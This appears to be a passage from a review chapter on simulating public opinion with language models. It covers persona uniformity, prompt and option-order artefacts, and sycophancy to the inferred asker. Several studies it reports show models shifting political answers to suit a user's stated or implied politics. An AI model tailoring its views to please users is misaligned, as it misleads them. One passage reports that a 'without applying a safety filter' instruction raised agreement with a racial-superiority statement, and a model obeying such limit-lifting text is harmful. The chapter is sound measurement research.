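In a real survey, a large group's answers are the weighted average of its subgroups' answers, so the result for all women combines the results for Black women, white women and so on. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested whether this also holds for simulated groups. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection.) They asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models two ANES questions, on abortion and unauthorised immigration. The most detailed personas covered 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion.

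With no persona, or with up to three traits, GPT-4's leading answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the personas also included religion, the leading answer across all of them was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Llama 3.1 405B made the same switch. The combined answers with and without religion are supposed to describe the same population, so they can't both be right. About half of the survey respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second.

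The researchers always added religion last, so religion itself, rather than the number of traits, may have caused the switch. Religion is the trait most closely related to abortion, and the models may have given it too much weight, as Suchecki and Florès's models did with the most relevant trait.

The simulated groups were also too uniform. On abortion, more than 95% of the answers were the same in 80% of GPT-4's groups, compared with 40% of the groups in the survey. On immigration, the figures were nearly 100% and 30%. The true difference is probably larger, because the survey's 6,475 respondents average only 16 per group, and small groups can be unanimous by chance.

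Li and colleagues suggest that models favour the most common answer because it is the best guess about an unknown person. Suppose that 60% of a group hold one view and 40% the other. A model that always gives the majority view will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that gives the two views in the right proportions will match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of the time. In general, if *p*ᵢ is the share of the group that holds view *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives it, the expected match is

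*U* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ,

which can never exceed the largest *p*.

This explanation fits post-training better than pre-training. In pre-training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so a model that always put nearly all its probability on the 60% view would have a very high average penalty. The coin-flip experiments also support this, since base models followed stated odds better than their instruction-tuned versions.

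As a remedy, Li and colleagues also propose asking about many small groups separately and combining the answers. This produced more variety on abortion, but the same procedure gave GPT-4 the wrong leading answer. For women, it lowered the model's accuracy from about 0.5 to about 0.35.

### Right totals, wrong connections

A simulated population can match the real percentages on every question and still have unrealistic combinations of opinions. Suppose half of a population supports a carbon tax, half supports stricter gun laws, and these are mostly the same people. A simulation in which the two views are unrelated would match both totals but have far too many people who hold only one of them.

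In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in two methods of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, represent ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on posts from a Reddit forum where members of one group answer questions. Both methods produced 500 answers per group to each of 193 World Values Survey questions.

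The researchers averaged each group's answers to each question and correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. If the groups that value family more also respect authority more, for example, those two questions have a positive correlation. They then measured how well the simulated correlations matched the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. They repeated this for 12 broad topics.

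| Source of answers | Match on pairs of questions | Match on pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Fine-tuning (OpinionGPT) | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human answers, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did badly. For eight of the ten groups, fine-tuning matched the percentages on individual questions more closely, but the persona prompt did slightly better on the connections between questions. A researcher who checked only the percentages would have missed this and preferred fine-tuning. The persona prompt may have done better on the connections because all the personas came from one model, whereas each fine-tuned version learned from its own forum and may have diverged from the others.

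The test is limited because Phi-3 Mini is far smaller than leading models and each correlation is based on only ten overlapping groups. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can give one simulated person a believable set of opinions. The results of Suchecki and Florès are more informative on that question.

### An outsider's picture of the group

A model told to answer as a member of a group can also sound more like outsiders' idea of that group than like its members. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people in the US to write answers either as themselves or as a member of a group they didn't belong to. They then checked which set was closer to the answers of four models, including GPT-4, that had been told to speak as members of 16 groups.

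The researchers compared the texts in six ways for each of four models, which gives 24 comparisons per group for each question. When the question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, personas of white people were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the problem persisted for people with impaired vision and non-binary people and also appeared for women and Generation Z, but it was much less common for white people. It did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers.

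When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". This is how a sighted person might imagine that impaired vision shapes someone's view of immigration. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which rarely states its author's identity. When a text does name a group, someone outside that group may well have written it.

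All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't solve this, because the text turned into nonsense before it became as varied in meaning as human answers. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" in the prompt with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, worked better. It usually moved the answers closer to those of real group members, though not all the way. Names made less difference for white men and women.

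### What a persona can show about knowledge

A persona may convince readers just by repeating a stereotype they share. A stronger test uses questions on which the group's real answers differ from its reputation. For example, the models that Meister and colleagues tested overestimated how keen Democrats are to read. A model that had learned only the reputation would get such questions wrong but could still predict most votes.

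A poor persona is just as hard to interpret. The model may be unwilling to voice the view. Li and colleagues note that developers add guardrails against inflammatory statements, so a simulated population may lack some opinions that real people hold. The model may also know how opinion is divided but be unable to sample from it, a failure measured by the knowledge-to-simulation gap. This could explain much of the uniformity that Li and colleagues found, since they used the probabilities of single answers.

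Or the prompt may be at fault. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of a persona and the surface structure of a prompt change how models behave. The experiment with names is an example. If a model portrays Black men better when the prompt contains a name, its failure with the label "Black man" was not entirely due to a lack of knowledge.

When a model fails to answer as someone who holds a worldview, ignorance of that worldview is the likely explanation only if the model also can't recognise it or describe it in the third person.

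### Examples, fine-tuning and reasoning

If poor enactment often comes from the method, a better method should improve it. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) replaced demographic personas with people's known opinions. They trained a separate copy of a model on the political questionnaire answers of each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American voters. Each copy then had to predict the same person's or party's answers to questions left out of its training. The prompt named only the country, so the model could learn the person's or party's politics only from the training answers.

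The researchers first fine-tuned each copy on written arguments and answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a short rationale before each answer. It could earn as many points for using the required format as for matching the real answer, and it lost points if the rationale was longer or shorter than a target length. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

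The table shows results for the largest model, Magistral 24B. The score is macro-F1, which weights each answer option equally, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common answer. The Swiss questions had two options and the others had three.

| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | US voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Known answers placed in the prompt | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
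| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 60.6 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| Both | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Including examples in the prompt worked for the Swiss candidates but did worse than random guessing on the other two datasets. But in Meister and colleagues' tests, showing models a group's answers to five similar questions helped most of them, so the value of examples depends on the task.

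Reasoning helped less than the paper's title suggests. For the German parties, fine-tuning alone scored 25.7 points higher than putting examples in the prompt, and reasoning added only 1.3 more. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, adding reasoning lowered the score for US voters from 42.8 to 40.7. Asking for reasons without training may help even less. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models that had to give reasons answered more often, but their answers were no closer to people's.

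Training did not remove bias either. The Swiss copies were more centrist and more conservative than the candidates they imitated, so the left-wing lean that other researchers have found in default answers does not always carry over when a model answers as someone else.

Training gives a model new information about a person, so a good score afterwards doesn't prove that the original model knew that person's views. But the test questions were new, and the Swiss copies had learned from only 48 answers and the American copies from 67. To do better than chance, they probably had to use what the model already knew about which opinions tend to go together. That knowledge was of limited help with the US voters, for whom the best score was 45.4, compared with 33.3 for random guessing.

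## Wording, option order and answer format

Nearly every result so far comes from a prompt that someone could have written differently. A researcher could list the answers to Pew's gun question from "not at all" to "a great deal", label them 1 to 4, or rephrase the question. A language model often changes its answer when the prompt changes in these ways, while a person with a settled view would not. How much this matters depends on whether the conclusions change too.

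### Changes that should not matter

Reordering the options, relabelling them or paraphrasing the question does not change the question's meaning, so if a model's answer changes, the difference is measurement error. Asking a model what experts think is a different question from asking what it thinks, so a difference between those answers is not an error. Liu and Ren even count a large difference between them as a success.

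*Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 versions of each World Values Survey item. It reports that even capitalising "God" or spelling "organisation" with a *z* instead of an *s* sometimes changed the distribution of a model's answers.

Other changes are harder to classify. Translators try to preserve a question's meaning, but a word may carry a different tone in Turkish. Adding a "no preference" option lets a model give an answer it couldn't give before. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, can reverse the options or change their labels to test for error. It can also remove "don't know" or the midpoint of a scale, which changes the available answers. A researcher who counts the effects of all these changes as "prompt sensitivity" will overstate the error.

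### A preference for the letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance. The researchers determined the models' answers from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done.

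People's answers are much more evenly divided on some of these questions than on others. Answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, for example, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. But how evenly a base model spread its answers depended mostly on the model's size and very little on the question.

To find out why, the researchers put the answers in every possible order while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. For the longest questions and for OpenAI's models, they used only a sample of orders. The paper illustrates the method with the question about giving birth. When A means "yes", a model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When A means "no", it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. As a share of the two answers' combined probability, "yes" gets 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, so the model's response depends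 mostly on the letter. The average over both orders, which the researchers call the *adjusted response*, is 52% "yes".

They measure the preference for A as

A-bias = average probability of the option labelled A − 1/*k*,

where *k* is the number of options. In the example this is 0.86 − 0.50, or 0.36. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and post-training did not reduce it.

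The researchers suspected that small models prefer "A" because so many English sentences start with it. They replaced the label "B" with "I", which starts even more sentences, and the small models then preferred "I". Labels with more similar frequencies, such as "R", "S" and "N", somewhat weakened the preference for particular letters but strengthened the preference for particular positions, so choosing better labels is not enough to remove the bias.

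Averaged over the option orders, the base models' probabilities were nearly equal across the options on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but all were closer on average to a uniform guess than to the answers of the US population or any single state. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

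These questions are an odd test of opinions, because they ask about "this person" without describing anyone. But much the same pattern appeared with the Pew and World Values Survey questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA.

### When an even answer looks like agreement

If a model always spreads its probability evenly over the options, any difference between its alignment scores with two groups comes entirely from how the groups answered. Suppose one group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options and another splits 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Their Wasserstein distances from a uniform answer are 0.5 and 1.1, which gives alignment scores of 0.83 and 0.63. The model seems to represent the first group much better, but only because that group's answers are closer to uniform.

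In every survey they examined, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to represent a group better the more evenly its answers were divided. This casts doubt on some of OpinionQA's findings. The base models it tested came closest to moderates, Protestants, Roman Catholics and people with low incomes. Of the ideological, religious and income groups, these also have the most evenly divided answers. Of the age and marital-status groups, people aged 65 or over and widowed people have the least evenly divided answers, and every model matched them poorly.

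The researchers suggest that the shift of OpenAI's post-trained models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be an artefact, but this is less convincing. They did not test OpenAI's models on the Pew questions because of the cost. Santurkar and colleagues ran a relevant test, in which they shuffled the answer options into one random order per question and used the same order for every model. The table shows the alignment scores before and after shuffling.

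| Model | Conservatives, Pew's order | Liberals, Pew's order | Conservatives, shuffled | Liberals, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.791 | 0.782 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.686 | 0.727 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.661 | 0.708 |

The two post-trained models match liberals better than conservatives whether or not the options are shuffled, and shuffling widens the gap. A preference for certain letters or positions therefore can't easily explain their liberal lean, though it may well explain why the base models seemed to resemble moderates and people with low incomes. The lean also doesn't seem to arise only because liberals' answers are more evenly divided. If it did, davinci should match liberals better too, but with shuffled options it matches conservatives slightly better.

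The scores are less stable than the ranking of the groups. The paper describes a small drop for all models after shuffling, but davinci's overall score rose from 0.791 to 0.804. On a subset of 500 questions, adding an instruction to select one of the options raised its score by about 0.05.

Option order seems to matter less in some newer models. *AuAu* (2026), which tested authoritarian attitudes in models including Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, found that reversing the options changed the average multiple-choice score by only 0.03. This is an average across models, so larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Small models can still be very sensitive to order. Williams and colleagues found that reversing the scale moved Phi-3 Mini's average answer to a question by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

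### Why Mongolia ranked second

Evenly spread answers can mislead even if a model has no preference for any letter. For example, when Liu and colleagues used a prompt that named no country, OLMo-3.1-32B's written percentages closely matched Mongolian opinion. Both are spread almost evenly over the options. Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, just behind the United States, although the model had seen virtually no text in Mongolian.

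The paper also gives the score of a uniform guess. The last column below is calculated from those scores and shows how much of the distance from a uniform guess to a perfect match OLMo covers.

| Country | Uniform guess | OLMo | Share of the remaining distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 7% |

OLMo's raw scores for the United States and Mongolia are almost the same, but a uniform guess would get most of the Mongolian score. Relative to that baseline, OLMo's answers are much more American than Mongolian.

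When Liu and colleagues replaced the written percentages with their mixture of those percentages and letter probabilities, Mongolia fell to tenth place for OLMo and from 15th to 39th for Llama 3.1 70B. Comparing each score with that of a uniform guess is simpler, and it shows directly how much of a model's score comes from a country's answers being evenly divided.

### The Political Compass Test in 300 versions

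Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, studied how far prompts move a model on the Political Compass. They tested four Gemma 3 models and four Qwen 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their prompts varied in eight ways:

- the language, out of 14
- the introduction
- the wording of the instruction
- whether the statement or the options came first
- the labels, such as A to D or 1 to 4
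- the order of labels and answers
- the length of the persona description
- the wording of the persona description.

The last two apply only when the prompt assigns a persona. There were too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers drew 300 for each condition with *Latin hypercube sampling*, which makes each language, label type and so on appear about equally often. Since the website doesn't publish its scoring rule, they submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked out the weights from the results. Eighteen of the 62 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither.

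Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting the coordinates by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The wording of the instruction, the labels and the order of the options also had an effect. Storing the models' weights at lower numerical precision had the smallest effect. Slovenian and Persian could move a model about as much as French or German, so the shifts did not simply depend on how widely used a language is. The researchers see this mainly as drift in the measurement rather than as a sign that models adopt the politics of each language's speakers.

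Option order can bias the results of this test. The first option is normally "strongly disagree", and a model that always picked it would score 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis, so it would look authoritarian even though its answers didn't depend on the statements. The researchers therefore used four arrangements, reversing the answers, the labels, both or neither. Averaged over all four, a model that always picks the same position or label scores exactly in the centre.

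A model can score near the centre of a political test because it is moderate or because its answers don't depend on the content of the statements. Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre, but its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction on half of the statements, the share expected by chance, so its score isn't evidence of centrism.

The larger models leaned left-libertarian even after averaging. Gemma 3 27B's most probable answer was left-wing on 71% of the economic statements and libertarian on 70% of the social ones, and Qwen3-32B's was on 67% and 69%. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing with everything can't explain this, because agreement counts as left-wing on half of the economic statements and right-wing on the other half. The social statements aren't balanced, so the researchers separately scored those where agreement is libertarian and those where it is authoritarian, then averaged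 the two results. The study is strong evidence that the lean is a response to the statements themselves, though nearly a third of the answers leaned the other way.

One of the introductions used in the 300 versions includes an instruction to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". In a separate chat test, this instruction raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. Because the instruction changes the task, researchers who want to know a model's default should analyse those results separately instead of averaging them with results from neutral introductions.

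The English-only chat test let models write an answer before choosing an option. Scores were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian in ordinary chat than in direct multiple choice. Only 12 prompts per model were directly comparable, and the uncertainty intervals include zero, so the size and direction of this effect are unclear.

### When the first letter and the reply disagree

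The option letter to which a model assigns the highest probability can differ from the option it chooses in its written answer. *My Answer is C* measured how often this happens with six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in each written answer, with 99% accuracy on a labelled test set.

The first letter and the written reply disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Refusals explain part of the mismatch, but many replies disagreed with the letter for other reasons. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

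To make the answer format clearer, one prompt included a dummy question whose answer was "C". C was then Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt simply told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Santurkar and colleagues had used the same template in one of their robustness checks, which therefore introduced its own bias.

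Written answers were also less sensitive to option order in every model except Mixtral. *Look at the Text* likewise found written answers more robust when the two methods disagree. The choice of method also affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% by its written answers but only 34.9% by its first letters. A recognition test that relies on letters could therefore miss views that a model can identify.

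All of these models are old, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger ones. Debevc and colleagues avoid most of the problem in their chat test by reading the letter after the model has written its answer. The letter matched the written position 95.0% of the time when both were clear, but only 75.3% of the time for Gemma 3 1B.

### Cultural surveys and the missing middle option

The same difficulties affect claims about which culture a model resembles. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the answer scale and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. Changing the format could therefore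 move a model further than a typical country is from the international average. This is a demanding standard, because national averages differ much less than individuals do, but it is the relevant one for a study that matches models to countries.

The researchers also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated them. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (0.770) but almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). It is debatable whether this is measurement error, since people may also change their minds when they have to justify a choice.

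In another experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth point, it chose that option every time.

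Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result came largely from its format. But the two scales measure different things. The four-point scale shows whom the model favours when it has to favour someone, and the five-point scale shows whether it favours anyone when it doesn't have to. The five-point result is more relevant to a claim about the model's default, but a developer whose system must rank people would still have reason to worry about the four-point result.

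### What each remedy can fix

Researchers have several remedies for these problems, and each deals with a different source of error.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the order and labels | A preference for a letter or position | A habit of agreeing or disagreeing |
| Average over paraphrases | The quirks of one wording | Any bias that all the wordings share |
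| Repeat the same prompt | Chance differences between replies | Every effect of the prompt |
| Read the written reply | A mismatch between letter and reply | Effects of wording and order on the reply |
| Compare with a uniform guess | Credit for matching evenly divided groups | Errors in the model's answers |
| Report the spread across prompts | False precision | The errors themselves |

Randomising takes little effort. Williams and colleagues reversed the scale for half of their samples and converted the answers back afterwards, and QSTN can do this automatically. Repeating a prompt helps least, especially at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same reply each time. Debevc and colleagues found that lower temperatures made answers sharper but more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so a model that gives consistent answers to one wording can still change them when the wording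 changes.

Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the result by changing the format. These steps make it harder to report only the prompts that gave a striking answer, but they don't make any single prompt more accurate.

Averaging has a limit that more prompts can't overcome. Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's default position *T*, and prompt number *i* gives the result

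*T* + *B* + *e*ᵢ,

where *B* is a bias that all the prompts share and *e*ᵢ is an error specific to that prompt. If these errors are independent and average out to zero, with a standard deviation of *s*, the average over *n* prompts has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. With *s* at 0.8 compass points, 16 prompts reduce it to 0.2 and 64 prompts to 0.1. But the average still settles on *T* + *B*, however many prompts the researcher adds.

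For example, if ten paraphrases of the gun question all list "a great deal" as option A, a model that prefers A will exaggerate the role of easy access to guns in all ten, and averaging the answers won't correct this. Randomising the order helps because the preference for A then favours different answers, so the errors cancel out. It doesn't remove a habit of disagreeing, because the model can choose "strongly disagree" wherever it appears. That requires statements worded in both directions. And if every version is multiple choice, rewording won't show whether the model would take the other side in an essay, as the models in Röttger and colleagues' study often did.

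Questions with a known answer can help explain why a model's answers change when the options are reordered. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares belief questions with objective ones for this reason. If the model's answers to both change, the format is probably the cause. If only its answers to the belief questions change, it can evidently handle the format, and it may have no settled default on those questions to measure.

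## Who the model takes the asker to be

People often answer a survey question differently depending on who asks it. Survey researchers call this an *interviewer effect* and have studied it for decades. In 1988, Anderson, Silver and Abramson examined how the interviewer's race affected what Black Americans said about race in national election surveys. People routinely adjust what they say to suit their listeners, so this effect can occur without anyone lying.

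Even without an interviewer, a prompt can contain clues about who is asking. A question followed by lettered options looks more like a survey than a message to a friend. If the model is sycophantic, its default answer may partly reflect what a survey researcher would probably want to hear. Averaging over multiple-choice paraphrases would not remove this error, since they all look like surveys.

### Changing only the asker

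In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied the asker's stated identity while keeping each question and its options the same. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's political typology quiz, and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which they had separate answers from Democrats and Republicans. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

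Each model first answered every question with no introduction. The researchers then repeated both quizzes and the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most, with five different introductions and with none. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

When the asker gave no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. For each Pew question, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether each model's answer was closer to the Democrats' answers or the Republicans'. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of all questions. The table gives the corresponding share for the 500 most divisive questions.

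| Stated asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's default |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative's introduction was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." It lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and left every model closer to Republicans on most of the questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved from the left half of the scale to the right half, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed in the left half.

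The matching introduction for a progressive Democrat raised the share by only 10 to 17 points. Introductions from askers who said they worked for a progressive or a conservative think tank produced a smaller imbalance in the same direction. Introducing the asker as a university researcher made little difference, so the large shift comes from the politics in the introduction and not from having an introduction at all. The researcher introduction would also make little difference if the models already treated an unidentified asker as a researcher.

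Törnberg and Schimmel report that the average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left (0.081 compared with 0.010 in distance). The imbalance is real, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the leftward shift is so small. When they averaged four runs instead of using one, the leftward shift was zero and the rightward shift barely changed.

### Little room to move left

The imbalance could mean that models already assume by default that the asker wants a left-leaning answer, so the label "progressive Democrat" adds little information. It could also be a ceiling effect, in which the default answers are so close to the Democrats' that they can't move much closer. Or training may have made models resist conservative cues in particular.

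Törnberg and Schimmel compare the six models to argue against the idea that models resist the conservative asker. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for the progressive one (−0.79). A ceiling would predict both results, because a model that starts further left has less room to move left and more room to move right. Törnberg and Schimmel take this pattern as a sign that models accommodate the asker, since a model with a firm left-wing ideology should have moved less for the conservative.

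Every model moved a long way to the right, so the correlations are hardly needed to argue against resistance. But a ceiling doesn't explain why the default is so far left. A model could lean left because of its training text, whoever is asking, and also shift towards any asker who names a party. It would then have a lot of room to move towards a conservative and very little to move towards a progressive, which would produce the same imbalance without any guess about an unnamed asker.

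The correlations are also weaker than they look. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 has a p-value of about 0.06. The default score is also part of both quantities, because each shift is the difference from the default score. If two models with default scores of −1.2 and −0.4 both score +0.5 for a conservative, the first has moved by 1.7 and the second by 0.9. The model that leaned further left has moved further, but only because both ended at the same score.

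### What the models expect the asker to want

The researchers also tested the models' guess about the asker more directly. On the 30 most divisive Pew questions, they asked each model which option "the person asking this question wants to hear" and then asked for its own answer. When the asker had no introduction, the models named the Democrat-coded option (the one Democrats favoured most relative to Republicans) in 75% of cases and the Republican-coded option in 11%. They named the Democrat-coded option in 87% of cases for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative asker.

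When the researchers asked for a description of the likely asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. Most of those replies cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies as evidence of how models read the prompt, not of how they arrive at an answer, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. A model's judgment of which option is correct might also influence its guess about what the asker wants, rather than the other way around. If it rates the Democrat-coded option as correct, it may simply assume that the asker wants the correct answer. The question also presupposes that the asker hopes for a particular option.

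Another of their results fits the theory poorly. The models also rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and the average was 3.9. Törnberg and Schimmel describe this as slightly left of centre, but it is only 0.1 below the midpoint. An asker that close to the centre doesn't explain a strong lean.

A better test uses an asker who is neither a partisan nor a researcher. If models lean left to please an academic, they should lean left less for a retiree. The researchers tried three such askers with the same 30 questions. The table shows how far the answers were from those of real Democrats, averaged over the six models.

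| Stated asker | Distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 0.188 |
| Student doing civics homework | 0.248 |
| None | 0.255 |
| Retiree who got the survey in the mail | 0.288 |
| "Ordinary American" | 0.290 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.724 |

The answers moved slightly to the right when the asker was a retiree or an ordinary American, by less than a tenth as much as when the asker was a conservative. Most of the shift for the ordinary American came from GPT-5, whose distance rose from 0.172 to 0.315. Four of the other five models moved by less than 0.03. GPT-5's default may therefore depend noticeably on who seems to be asking, but the others leaned about as far left for an ordinary American as for an unnamed asker. With only 30 questions, the figures for single models are rough.

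Törnberg and Schimmel say that the baseline lean is real, and they don't claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt. They doubt that anyone can easily define such a prompt, since "retiree" and "student" may carry political associations too. They claim that a standard audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to the person it infers is asking. The study shows that stating the asker's party can reverse a model's answers. It doesn't show how much of the default lean comes from the model's guess about an unnamed asker, but the results for non-partisan askers suggest that the amount is small for most of these models.

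### A clue about the asker or an instruction

The phrase "As a conservative Republican" is meant to describe the asker, but a model could take it as a role to play. The shift would then come from the model playing that role rather than from sycophancy.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that instruction-following almost certainly contributes but can't be the only cause, because models predicted that a Democrat-coded answer would be welcome even when the prompt contained nothing like an instruction. But that result concerns the default prompt and doesn't show how a model interprets the conservative's sentence. They also cite the correlation between default lean and rightward shift, but instruction-following would produce that correlation too. Models that all followed an instruction to answer as a conservative would end up in similar places, so those that started further left would move further,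 as in the example above.

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) compared telling ChatGPT-3.5 who the user was with telling it who to be. The model was given statements from a German voting-advice questionnaire, with prompts that introduced leading politicians as either "I am" or "You are". Its default answers had a 54.7% match with those of the conservative CDU-CSU. The match rose to 63.4% when the user claimed to be the party's parliamentary leader, Friedrich Merz, and to 67.8% when the model was told to be Merz. For the Greens' leader, "I am" had the larger effect. The match with her party rose from 63.5% to 73.0% with "I am" and to 70.0% with "You are".

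This old model treated a user's introduction much like a role. Batzner and colleagues prefer the term "personalization" to "sycophancy" because a change in the answers doesn't show an intention to flatter.

Other experiments make it clearer that the identity belongs to the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* placed a description of the user's political group in a labelled block of the system prompt and asked for an opinion on a news item. All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the user's group. The most responsive, Kimi K2.5, moved up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left on a scale from −10 to 10.

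The same study tested users who stated an opinion but no identity, and Kimi K2.5 moved away from their opinions. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to a group label tended to respond least to an opinion (rank correlation −0.76). An audit that varied only the label would therefore rank the models very differently from one that varied only the opinion.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their views over seven messages instead of using labels, and then ask, for instance, whether abortion should be legal. The users never asked the model to adopt a view. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. The shifts of 1.6 and 2.0 points are nearly equal, so the large imbalance in Törnberg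 and Schimmel's study is not a general rule.

A model can infer an asker's ideology without tailoring every political answer to it. All six systems could tell where a user stood politically when asked to place the user on a scale from conservative to liberal. But when the conversation turned from abortion to gun control, which the user had not mentioned before, only Grok 4.3 shifted its position to suit the user's politics. The other five had usually declined to take a position on abortion.

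Newer models still respond to a stated ideology. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put short user biographies before survey questions. On a five-point scale, the answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had only small effects.

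Users can also signal their politics through their choice of words. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced terms such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", open-weight models switched sides on 16.9% of the matched questions and closed models on 4.2%. This is weaker evidence that models guess who is asking, because a loaded term also changes what the question implies, and a model might respond to that implication without inferring anything about the asker.

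### Personalisation in real accounts

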